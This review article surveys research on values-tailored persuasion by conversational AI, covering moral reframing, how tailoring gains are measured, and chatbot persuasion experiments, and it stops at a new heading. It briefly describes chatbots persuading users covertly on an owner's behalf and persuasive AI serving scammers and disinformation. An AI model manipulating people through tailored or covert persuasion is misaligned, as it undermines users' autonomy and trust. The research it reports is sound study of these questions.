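# Values-tailored persuasion by conversational AI and the risk of audience backlash

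## What values-tailored persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Values-tailored persuasion means choosing or wording arguments to fit what a particular person or group values. The idea dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal advised persuaders to start from principles the listener already accepts. A conversational AI, a program such as ChatGPT that answers in ordinary language, can now do this for each person separately. It can ask or guess what someone values, argue in those terms, and change its arguments when the replies suggest it guessed wrong.

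In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, argue for transgender rights in conversations with American adults, using arguments matched to each person's values. If a person's questionnaire answers put preventing harm first, the chatbot described the depression and anxiety that transgender people suffer and asked about protections that could reduce both. If loyalty came first, it brought up families who had stood by a transgender relative and transgender veterans who had served their country.

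Values-tailored persuasion, which psychologists call moral reframing, means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the listener already holds. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, give the example of same-sex marriage, where an advocate seeking conservative support will probably do better to call gay Americans proud and patriotic than to say they deserve equal rights. People seldom argue this way unprompted, whereas a chatbot will at least try whenever its instructions call for it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, describe two earlier experiments in which participants were asked to win over political opponents and fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values.

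In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that persuasive AI systems would let scammers, spreaders of disinformation and people running coercive personalised campaigns work without the human labour that has so far limited them. Tailored persuasion also serves health campaigns that fit their advice to a smoker's own reasons for quitting, and charities that fit their appeals to the donor.

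### Values, attitudes and behaviour

A value is something a person considers important across many situations, such as family, independence or equal treatment. An attitude is narrower, and Albarracín and Zhou (2025) define it as an evaluation in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*. They distinguish it from a belief, which is a judgement of how probable something is, and from behaviour, which is overt action. For example, someone may believe that a carbon tax would cut emissions, dislike the tax, and vote for it anyway. Values-tailored persuasion normally tries to change an attitude by tying it to a value the person already has, without trying to change the value itself.

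Intention lies between attitude and behaviour. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) asked people whether volunteering for a made-up organisation would be enjoyable (attitude), whether they would be willing to do it in future (intention), and whether they would accept an invitation in an imagined phone call (a decision, though not actual volunteering). A gain at one stage may not lead to a gain at the next. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, note that changing an answer in an anonymous survey often has no consequences, while a donation costs money. Ratings of the message itself are even weaker evidence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, because people's opinion of an agent may not match what they go on to think or do.

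Tailoring to values is one form of message matching, which means fitting a message to some characteristic of its audience. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 702 experiments, separates matching to motives (goals, needs, values) from matching to demographic facts such as age or to beliefs such as how risky a habit seems. For example, a sunscreen campaign that tailors to beliefs would give more health arguments to people who doubt that sunscreen matters for their health. A campaign that tailors to motives would argue from appearance to those among them who care more about looks than health. Tailoring to personality might mean writing a livelier message for an outgoing reader. Tailoring to prior opinion means answering the reasons a person has given for a view, which may or may not reveal the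 values behind it.

Microtargeting, a term from political campaigning, means sending different messages to different people according to data about them, and it covers all of these kinds of tailoring. A party that sends its pensions leaflet only to people over 65 is microtargeting without knowing anybody's values. Results for one kind of tailoring therefore do not automatically apply to another, and part of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating them as the same. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and reports a proposal that personalisation must use richer psychological traits, such as moral foundations, to be effective.

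### Moral foundations theory

Much of the research on values-tailored persuasion uses moral foundations theory to describe people's values. The theory sorts moral concerns into five groups: care (preventing suffering), fairness (equal treatment and rights), loyalty (standing by one's group), authority (respect for tradition and rank) and purity, also called sanctity (keeping the body and sacred things from contamination). Researchers score people with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally are to judging right and wrong, and how much they agree with statements such as that all children need to learn respect for authority.

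The theory's best-known claim is that American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla note that everyone values all five to some degree, so the difference is one of emphasis. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that people exaggerate the gap.

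Critics doubt both the list of foundations and how widely it applies. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which the link between the foundations and political orientation was close to zero in Black samples. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* adds that the influence of ideology depends on which group the moral question is about. However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for five distinct moralities across 30 societies, although individual questions tracked them differently in Western and non-Western countries. Using data from 464,229 respondents, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Morality* that the model fits the questionnaire answers much better once it allows for the two types of item, so a score partly reflects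 how the question was asked. A revised questionnaire, which Wild, Fobi and Möhring tried with trainee teachers in Ghana, has six dimensions because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

Tailoring is weakest when it infers a person's values from their party. A person's own questionnaire answers are imperfect, but they provide some evidence about that person. Assuming that a conservative values loyalty is a guess based on a group average, and even that average may not hold in some populations.

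### What a tailored agent does

The work of such an agent falls into five steps, which the transgender-rights experiment shows in a simple form.

1. It forms a picture of the person. Crabtree and colleagues used the questionnaire. Commercial chatbots have other material, since ChatGPT and Claude let users state their interests and values and also store memories of past conversations.
2. It chooses a frame, meaning the value from which to argue.
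3. It converses. Here the exchange ran to about six turns, and the instructions told the model to draw out the person's values, affirm them, connect them to the policy and avoid open argument.
4. It observes the response. One participant said that only personally knowing a transgender person would make a difference.
5. It adjusts. The chatbot turned to the experiences of families and asked whether hearing from them would be of interest.

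A chatbot instructed to tailor its arguments to a person's values may not do so. When Crabtree and colleagues had a second model score the transcripts, they found that the chatbot relied most on fairness in roughly nine in ten conversations, whatever the participant's own priorities. It used both of a person's top two foundations in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%.

A message may therefore be matched (it supports the recipient's values), neutral (it does not touch them), or mismatched (it conflicts with them). Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues place these on a continuum, so a message can conflict mildly with a minor concern or strongly with a central one. Conversations also differ in claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims they contain. If the tailored version of a conversation contains more of these claims than the untailored one, comparing the two cannot separate the effect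 of tailoring from the effect of the additional claims.

### Measuring the effect

The standard design is a randomised experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a chatbot argue for the statement, and asked again. A randomly chosen control group had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average apart from the conversation, so the difference between their final ratings estimates its effect. Adjusting for each person's first rating makes the estimate more precise.

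Researchers report the result in several units. The simplest is points on the 0–100 scale, usually written as percentage points. Studies with other scales divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group, so that results from a five-point scale and a 100-point scale can be compared. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and raised the share of people on the side argued by 21 percentage points. The 0.49-point shift equals about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, so comparing the 21-point rise in share with another study's average shift would make the effect look nearly twice as strong as it was.

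Meta-analyses often use the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and here measures how strongly the outcome is associated with which message a person received. For two groups of equal size, the difference in SD units is 2r/√(1 − r²). Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average of r = .20 for matching to motives, which is about 0.41 SD. Other kinds of matching usually have r < .10, which is less than about 0.20 SD.

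All these figures depend on what the tailored message is compared with. Suppose researchers randomly divide 4,000 people into four equal groups. Support for a policy averages 40 out of 100 in each group, with a standard deviation of 25. After a values-tailored chat, the first group's average is 51. The other three groups serve as controls.

| Control group | Average afterwards | Lead of the tailored chat | Question the lead answers |
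|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 41 | 10 points (0.40 SD) | What does such a conversation do, compared with nothing? |
| Neutral chat, say about holidays | 42 | 9 points (0.36 SD) | What does the persuasion do, beyond time spent with a chatbot? |
| Untailored persuasive chat | 50 | 1 point (0.04 SD) | What does fitting the arguments to the person add? |

Only the last row isolates the tailoring gain, which is the effect of a tailored message minus that of the best untailored message on the same issue. A newspaper could truthfully report the first row as "values-tailored chatbot shifts opinion by ten points", though an untailored message would have produced nine of those points.

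Crabtree and colleagues chose the no-conversation control because they considered it the comparison that matters for policy, but they state that it cannot separate the effect of matching people's values from the effect of a persuasive conversation in general. This control also led to uneven dropout, with 12.2% of the chatbot group leaving before the first set of outcome questions, against 1.5% of the control group. Those who left may have been the people annoyed by a conversation about transgender rights. The estimated gain in warmth towards transgender people was about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the lower bound fell to −2 under the least favourable assumptions about who had left. Hackenburg and colleagues and Velez and colleagues both used a neutral chat as the control, which reduces this problem by asking everyone for a similar effort but also cannot isolate the effect of tailoring.

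The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with unpersonalised persuasion and found a gain of 0.43 points. Their personalisation drew on prior opinions, the reasons people gave for them, and demographic and political details, so the result is only indirect evidence about tailoring to values. The same experiments show why the definition compares a tailored message with the best untailored one. A model told only to be persuasive had an effect of 8.34 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. A researcher who compared a tailored chat with the weaker version could find a "tailoring gain" of two points that would disappear in a comparison with the better generic prompt.

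Comparing a tailored message with a mismatched one exaggerates the benefit of tailoring even more. If a fifth group in the invented example had heard arguments based on the wrong values and finished at 46, the tailored chat would lead it by 5 points, but 4 of those points would come from the damage done by the mismatch. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects where the other message conflicted with people's motives. The average of r = .20 includes many comparisons of this sort, so it overstates the gain from tailoring.

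### Reactance, reversal and backlash against the source

Writers on persuasion use "backfire" and "backlash" for several different events. Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that follow when people feel their freedom to decide is threatened. It happens during or just after the message, and researchers detect it by asking people how irritated they felt or what objections came to mind. Reversal means that opinion moves away from the position argued, compared with a control group. Backlash against the source means that people trust or use the persuader or platform less, whether or not their opinion on the issue changes.

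Any of these can occur alone. A voter may resent a pushy chatbot and still become more favourable to the policy. Reversal can occur without anger if a reader finds an argument so weak that the position looks worse than before. And a user whom a chatbot has persuaded may later learn that its owner had told it to argue that side, and cancel the subscription but keep the new opinion. Velez and colleagues refer to this third kind when they write that a chatbot which raises a political topic unprompted risks detection and lower use. A survey about the policy alone would miss it, so researchers have to ask about trust or record whether people come back.

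Reversal has the strictest test, because the message must do worse than no message at all. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, use "backfire" for negative effects of matching in general, whereas Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues illustrate it with people who become less likely to act than if they had received no persuasive message. In the invented example, the mismatched chat ended at 46, which was worse than the untailored chat but not a reversal, because people who had no conversation ended at 41. Caffier and colleagues found a penalty in one of their two experiments for charity appeals written to fit somebody else's profile. Every participant in that experiment read six appeals, so there was no comparison group to show whether sending no appeal would have raised more.

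## How fitting a message to a person's values changes attitudes

Appealing to someone's values can strengthen an argument only if those values are related to why the person holds the attitude. This idea comes from the functional theory of attitudes, which psychologists developed in the 1950s. Daniel Katz and other early theorists held that an attitude serves a purpose for the person who has it, and that changing the attitude requires addressing that purpose. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues list five purposes from this early work. An attitude can help someone obtain rewards and avoid costs (utilitarian), get along with others (social-adjustive), express personal values (value-expressive), make sense of the world (knowledge) or protect self-esteem (ego-defensive).

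Two people with the same attitude can therefore need different arguments. Suppose a woman opposes a wind farm because it would lower the price of her house, while her neighbour opposes it because he feels the village owes it to earlier generations to keep the valley as it is. Compensation would address her objection but not his, though he might listen to someone who described the turbine rent as a way for old farming families to stay on their land.

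In 1985 Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono tested the theory using self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to suit the company. High self-monitors, who care a good deal about social relations, responded more to appeals that addressed social concerns, while low self-monitors responded more to claims about a product's quality.

### How a matched argument is supposed to work

Values-tailored persuasion applies the theory to attitudes that express values. For example, a liberal who cares about equality might oppose high military spending without seeing a connection between the two. Suppose a message argues that the army gives poor recruits an income and a standing they could not get elsewhere. Because the message concerns equality, the reader pays attention and gives the information more weight. The reader may then come to see military spending as serving equality, and has less reason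 to argue back because they can accept the point without giving up the value. If all this happens, the reader's support for the spending rises.

Researchers have tested some of these steps better than others. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) used this military example and measured the middle step, whether readers came to see the policy as serving the value. Liberals who read the equality argument were more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this change statistically accounted for part of their greater support. The argument's novelty did not explain the result once the analysis included both factors. Feinberg and Willer did not study what readers thought and felt as they read. They cite earlier work in which a matched message "feels right" and the feeling carries over to the issue, and they suggest that people may not examine moral arguments closely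 because they judge them by intuition. The theory therefore predicts that people argue back less, but these experiments did not test this directly.

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) point out a rival explanation: conservatives who read an argument in conservative terms may assume its writer is also conservative and trust the argument for that reason. If this explains much of the effect, the same words would be less persuasive from a source that readers do not see as one of their own.

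### The moral reframing experiments

The 2013 paper tried to explain why American liberals are more concerned about the environment than conservatives are. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces on environmental issues for how much they drew on each of the five moral foundations. Care scored highest in both. On a scale from 0 to 6, the videos averaged 3.66 for care and 2.21 for purity. Conservatives had apparently heard environmental arguments mostly in terms that matter more to liberals.

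Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 Americans to read one of three texts. The care text described the destruction people cause and urged readers to protect nature, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked land. The purity text described how contaminated the environment has become and urged readers to clean it, with pictures of smog, a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking dirty water. The neutral text was a history of neckties.

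Among the more conservative participants, those who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the care text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. The care group therefore scored about 0.2 points below the necktie group, which the researchers treat as no effect, and this gap makes up about a third of the 0.60. Liberals answered much the same whichever text they read. The purity text also aroused more disgust, especially in conservatives, and disgust accounted for part of the change in attitude. The pictures make this harder to interpret, because a photograph of someone drinking filthy water could have an effect of its own.

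The 2015 paper extended the method to other issues and to liberal audiences. Participants read an article of roughly 260 to 350 words, then rated their support on five-point scales.

| Issue and sample | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Lead of the reframed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 258 people | Purity: more uninsured people means more disease and infection | Fairness: health care is a right | 0.38 among conservatives |
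| Military spending, 306 people | Fairness: service helps the disadvantaged overcome poverty | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation | 0.52 among liberals |
| Same-sex marriage, 261 people | Loyalty: gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | 0.58 among conservatives |
| Same-sex marriage, same sample | Loyalty, as above | History of skiing | 0.52 among conservatives |
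| English as the official language, 278 people | Fairness: immigrants who learn English face less discrimination | History of neckties | 0.42 among liberals |

The same-sex marriage experiment is the most informative of these because it included both the usual fairness argument and a neutral text about skiing. Conservatives who read the fairness argument ended up almost exactly as supportive as those who read about skiing, so nearly all of the loyalty argument's lead came from its own effect and not from irritation at the fairness argument. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 1.02 points for the lead over the skiing text. Liberals who read the loyalty argument ended 0.44 points below those who read the fairness argument, so an advocate who sent the loyalty version to everyone might lose some enthusiasm among existing supporters.

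The experiment on official English came closest to individual tailoring, because Feinberg and Willer had participants fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as well as asking about their politics. The fairness argument raised support by 0.48 points among people who put unusual weight on fairness compared with the other foundations. Among those who put little weight on it, support was 0.20 points lower than in the necktie group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

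The purity argument raised conservatives' support for the Affordable Care Act, but for universal health care in general the gain was 0.26 points, with an interval (−0.02 to 0.54) that includes zero. Stanford News (2015) therefore slightly overstated the results when it reported that "in all cases" the messages were significantly more persuasive when they fit the audience's values.

These results describe people somewhat right of centre better than they describe committed conservatives. The samples leaned left, and the analyses estimated the "conservative" answer as that of someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), that person would score about 4.4 in the 2013 experiment and about 4.9 in the same-sex marriage experiment. None of these experiments compared the reframed text with the best argument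 that leaves values aside, such as evidence of what a policy costs and achieves. They show that a matched moral argument can persuade better than a badly matched one, and sometimes better than a neutral text, but they do not establish the tailoring gain defined earlier.

### Replications, failures and limits

Other researchers have had mixed results. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013) found that appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle. In *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg (2018) found that the method also works for criticism. Conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading an attack on him based on their own values. Day and colleagues (2014) found effects only among conservatives, and not in every study. Feinberg and Willer suggest that Day's messages, each a single sentence, may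 have been too short.

Matching messages to people's values first succeeded on environmental issues, but some of its clearest failures have since come from the same area. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that appeals to conservative values increased support for environmental protection. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tested this again in two preregistered studies. Appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intentions in either study. Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, wrote separate messages for loyalty, authority and purity. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla count that study among those in which reframing did not work.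 They also cite conflicting results on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In their 2019 review, Feinberg and Willer explained earlier failures by pointing to how researchers had written the messages. According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, reframing probably works only when a message arouses the right moral emotion and sounds right to the reader. This kind of explanation is plausible, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure after the fact. It is less convincing for the study by Kim and colleagues, who checked beforehand with 96 American adults that each message conveyed the intended value.

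A better explanation may be that researchers guessed people's values wrong. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that asked 3,455 people about their values instead of inferring them from politics. Care was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages matched to each person's top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy across the political spectrum, while wrong assumptions about values did harm among moderates and conservatives. Conservatives may well value purity more than liberals do, as moral foundations theory holds, and still value care more, in which case a purity message would miss the top value of most conservatives.

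An advocate who wins someone's agreement through reframing may find that person harder to bargain with afterwards. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) found that moral frames made people less willing to compromise, and their exploratory analyses suggest that anger and disgust help turn an opinion into a moral conviction. The 2013 purity text also worked partly through disgust.

### The 2022 meta-analysis

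The meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, which found an average effect of r = .20 for matching messages to motives, covers a much wider literature in which moral values are one motive among many. It pools 5,251 effects from experiments published up to December 2018, with 206,482 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the average is .18 to .22. Earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of tailoring found average effects of .06 to .10. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, r = .20 means a difference of about 10 points and r = .10 about 5.

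This evidence is mostly separate from the moral reframing experiments because it excludes analyses that treated the matched characteristic as a continuous scale, as Feinberg and Willer did with political ideology.

The average conceals differences between kinds of experiment. In the table below, the last column converts r into standard deviations.

| Kind of experiment | Average r | Effect in SD |
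|---|---|---|
| Message matched to something about the person | .17 | 0.35 |
| Message matched to the situation or product | .22 | 0.45 |
| Compared with a message that conflicts with the motive | .30 | 0.63 |
| Compared with a message that does not touch the motive | .19 | 0.39 |
| Compared with a generic message | .17 | 0.35 |
| Researchers created or prompted the motive | .22 | 0.45 |
| Researchers measured the motive | .17 | 0.35 |
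| Researchers inferred the motive from group membership | .14 | 0.28 |

Matching a message to a situation requires no knowledge of the individual. An advertiser can sell chocolate on its taste and granola bars on their nutritional value, because people usually want different things from them. Researchers can also prompt a motive, for instance by getting participants to think about safety before showing them a message about it. These experiments have larger effects than those that match messages to people's lasting characteristics, as values-tailored persuasion does. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggest that a prompted motive is active when the message arrives, whereas someone who usually cares about tradition may have other things in mind that day.

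The size of the effect depends most on which message the matched one is compared with, and the comparison with a generic message, at .17, comes closest to measuring the gain from tailoring. Good generic messages already suit many readers, since writers usually aim them at the average person. If much of the benefit of matching comes from avoiding conflict with people's values, a single inoffensive message might achieve most of it without anyone having to learn each recipient's values.

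The difference between measuring motives (.17) and inferring them from nationality or ethnic group (.14) was not statistically significant, although the few experiments that compared the two methods directly tended to favour measurement. All the figures in the table come from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one experiment. The categories also overlap, so the gain from matching a message to a person, rather than sending a good generic one, could be lower than either of the .17 figures in the table.

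The checks for bias are fairly reassuring. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues ran 152 tests on 11 possible sources of bias, including small samples and selective reporting, and 32 were significant. They suggest that chance may explain much of this, although chance alone would produce only about eight significant results at the usual 5% threshold. Of the 32, 18 pointed to inflated effects and 14 to effects that were too small, so any biases partly cancel out. Published articles and unpublished dissertations gave similar results overall. However, many of the effects from two-by-two designs, in which two kinds of people each receive one of two messages, only just reached statistical significance, which can happen when researchers or journals favour positive results.

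The spread of results matters more than the average for anyone planning a campaign. The 95% prediction interval, the range where a new effect would probably fall, usually ran from −.20 or lower to above .50. The researchers estimate that about one effect in ten would be −.20 or lower, meaning the matched message did clearly worse than the message it was compared with. They are highly confident that the average effect is positive, but only moderately confident that the next attempt will work.

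A campaign would also face harder conditions than most of these experiments. About 64% of them used students. Effects were larger for short messages seen once, and for consumer products than for health. They fell below r = .10 among patients and people at risk of a disease, though many of the experiments behind the smaller estimates concerned smoking, which is hard to change by any method. Effects also shrank with time, so .20 is probably too high a forecast for values-tailored messages to the general public.

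### Listening for values on the doorstep

In all the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance which values a message would appeal to. Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, tested what happens when the persuader has to find out the listener's values during the conversation. They worked with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, an organisation that provides abortions and campaigns for access to them. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before running the field experiment, which involved 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters.

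The conversations grew out of deep canvassing, in which canvassers spend longer with each voter than usual, listen without judging and tell stories from their own lives. According to KFF Health News, the organisation began using it in Maine in 2015, after gay rights advocates in California had tried it on same-sex marriage. The new element was moral reframing. Joshua Kalla told WABE, in *A new way to talk about abortion?*, that the canvassers listen for the moral values a voter emphasises, then make the case for abortion access in terms of those values. For example, a voter who kept returning to family responsibilities might hear about a mother who chose an abortion so she could look after the children she already had.

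A canvasser who listens can base the appeal on what the voter has just said, without having to guess from the voter's party.

Kalla, Levine and Broockman report large effects on voters' interest in taking action and "some evidence" of change in attitudes to abortion policy. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla say the same experiment increased support for abortion, which is firmer than the original wording. Planned Parenthood, which dates the field study to 2018, says it supports the idea that such conversations can affect behaviour, but interest in taking action is an intention, not behaviour.

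Surprisingly, the effect on interest in action was clearer than the effect on attitudes, though one would expect people to change their minds before they offer to help. Perhaps many of the voters already leaned towards abortion rights, and the conversation gave them a reason of their own to act. In that case, the experiment is better evidence about mobilising sympathisers than about winning over opponents.

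It is also hard to say how much the reframing contributed, because voters in these conversations received a stranger's time and attention and heard a personal story as well as a tailored argument. To support the reframing, the researchers cite an earlier study in which long canvassing conversations had no effect on abortion attitudes. The contrast is encouraging, but the two studies may have differed in other ways, including the canvassers and the voters. The cleanest test would randomly assign canvassers to listen and tell stories with or without reframing.

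### Shared values in online debates

Evidence also comes from ordinary arguments, in which nobody has told either side to use a particular frame. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied exchanges from 2013 to 2015 between a poster and a single commenter, drawn from 10,181 posts on social, moral and political subjects. More than 91% of the users had never received a delta.

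The researchers scored values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which distinguishes 19 values, such as achievement and concern for all people. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, labeled each comment as endorsing, opposing or not mentioning each value. The researchers calculated how far apart the poster and the commenter were on the values both had mentioned.

In a sample of 135 posts, each with at least one successful and one unsuccessful exchange, the distance in the opening exchange did not predict who would win a delta, but the distance over the whole conversation did. An increase of one standard deviation in that overall distance was associated with about 32% lower odds of success. One would expect this if commenters gradually learn what matters to the poster and argue in those terms.

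Who argues with whom may be part of the explanation. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh estimated the values that each of 704 commenters usually expressed, based on their comments under other posts. Commenters did slightly better with posters whose values already resembled theirs, and their odds of success fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of distance. Successful commenters did not depart further than others from the values they usually expressed. Neither measure distinguished people who had won three or more deltas from people who had won none. One might have expected a difference if adapting to the other person's values were a skill that made someone generally persuasive.

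The link between shared values and persuasion could also run in the opposite direction, because a poster who is starting to agree may adopt the commenter's way of talking and so express more similar values. The final scores draw on every comment in an exchange, so if these include the poster's concession, the concession itself may account for some of the apparent agreement on values.

Conversation length is another problem. Successful exchanges in this sample averaged 3.8 comments and unsuccessful ones 2.6, and longer exchanges gave both people more chances to mention values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh chose not to adjust for length because a longer conversation might be part of how agreement on values develops. This is reasonable, but it leaves open the possibility that patient or well-informed commenters both keep people talking and change their minds, whatever values they appeal to. An experiment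 could separate these explanations by randomly assigning commenters to argue from either the poster's values or evidence alone, with the same number of replies allowed.

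## What tailoring adds when a chatbot does the persuading

Researchers can randomise tailoring more easily with a chatbot than with human commenters or canvassers. They can have one model argue the same side of an issue with thousands of people, give it information about a random half of them, and attribute any difference in persuasion to that information. A canvasser who has learned to listen for voters' values would struggle to stop doing so with half of them.

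In several well-known experiments, people changed their minds after talking to a tailored chatbot, but the experiments did not compare it with an untailored one. Their results therefore combine the effect of hearing a well-argued case with the gain from tailoring. In the largest experiments to separate the two, the gain from personal information was about a twentieth of the effect of the argument itself.

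### A tailored chatbot against no chatbot

In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues randomly assigned 2,877 people to their tailored conversation about transgender rights or to no conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated how warmly they felt towards transgender people, how much they agreed with three statements about equal rights and legal protection, and how likely they were to sign a petition, share a message or talk to friends in support.

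The chatbot group scored higher on every measure. Depending on the statistical adjustments, its lead was 0.09 to 0.13 SD on the statements about rights, 0.23 to 0.28 SD on intentions, and 0.22 to 0.29 SD on an index that combined all the measures.

The evidence was much weaker a week later. With the most thorough adjustment, the lead in warmth fell from 3.9 points out of 100 to 1.7, and the lead in intentions fell from 0.23 SD to 0.04. The lead on the statements about rights stayed at 0.09 SD, but more than half of the participants had not come back, so the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

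There was no untailored chatbot for comparison, so these leads combine the effect of tailoring with the effect of hearing any argument at all. The uneven dropout described earlier makes even that combined effect less certain. Under the least favourable assumptions about who dropped out, only the gain in intentions stays above zero, at 0.07 SD.

Crabtree and colleagues used the transcripts to look for an effect of matching. They compared people by how many of their own top two moral foundations were among the two most prominent in their conversation with the chatbot. People with both ended about 4.8 points warmer towards transgender people than people with neither, after adjusting for starting warmth, politics, engagement with the conversation and other characteristics.

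If matching caused that difference, it would account for most of the chatbot's effect. The average conversation was about 60% matched, counting one shared foundation as half a match. Matching would therefore have added nearly 3 of the 4 to 5 points of warmth that the conversations produced.

There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The study did not randomise the degree of matching. The chatbot argued mainly from fairness whatever a person's profile, so a good match depended largely on whether that person already cared most about fairness and suffering. The analysis adjusts for people's scores on both, but it cannot adjust for everything that happened in the chat. For example, someone who is becoming more supportive of transgender rights may start talking about equal treatment, and the chatbot will then take up the theme. Better matching also did not predict any further gain in warmth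 a week later. Crabtree and colleagues themselves call the evidence suggestive.

In the same experiment, the chatbot had a weaker effect on responses to the rights statements among people who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority. Moral reframing should help most with these people, because the usual arguments for transgender rights neglect their values. But the chatbot barely changed its approach for them. Loyalty's share of the moral content was only about six percentage points greater in conversations with people who had the highest possible loyalty score than with people who had the lowest. The effect may therefore have been weaker because the chatbot failed to tailor its arguments, so the result is weak evidence of what well-tailored arguments would have done.

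### What a chatbot gains from advance information

Hackenburg and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2025 by randomly varying whether a chatbot had information about the person it was talking to. Their experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and they supplied the information in three ways.

- They added the person's starting attitude, and a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
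- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and party.
- They gave the same information to a second model, which chose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Without tailoring, the chatbots shifted opinion by 8.5 points. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points across all methods and studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added as much as a full point in any study. The simplest method, adding information to the chatbot's instructions, made no measurable difference in the first round of conversations but added 0.62 points in a second round with GPT-4o.

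This is the most precise estimate available of how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it has information about its listener, and it is clearly above zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter at scale. A campaign that talks to millions of people might well want an extra half-point if the data cost little.

The estimate of 0.43 points doesn't capture the whole effect of tailoring, however. It measures only what advance information adds to whatever a chatbot learns during the conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns, and both versions of the chatbot could adapt to what people said. Someone who objects to a housing policy because it would change the character of the village, for example, has revealed a good deal by the second turn. The chatbots also had no measure of people's values, although a written explanation of an opinion will often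 reveal some.

### How much there is for tailoring to gain

Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Write τᵢ(m) for the change that message m produces in person i. The most that perfect tailoring could add is then:

average over people of [the largest τᵢ(m) for each person] − [the largest average τ(m) that any single message achieves]

The first term describes a persuader who always picks the best message for each listener, and the second describes one who sends everybody the message that works best overall. If the same message works best for everyone, the two terms are equal and even perfect data about the audience don't help the persuader.

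Suppose argument A moves half of an audience by 10 points and the other half by 6, while argument B does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves the audience by an average of 8 points. A persuader who always knows which argument to use on each person averages 10, a gain of 2. One who guesses right three times out of four averages 9, a gain of 1, and one who guesses at random gains nothing.

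Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only a little in what persuades them, which would explain the small gain from tailoring. If messages A and B each moved their better audience by 8.5 points and their worse one by 7.5, perfect tailoring would add half a point.

But a chatbot that guessed poorly could produce the same figure. With the original 10 and 6, it would gain 0.44 points if it picked the right argument 61% of the time. The experiments cannot show whether the audience hardly varies or the audience does vary and the model is only slightly better than chance at choosing arguments for it. Better data or a better model could raise the gain only in the second case.

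### Moral reframing among eight strategies

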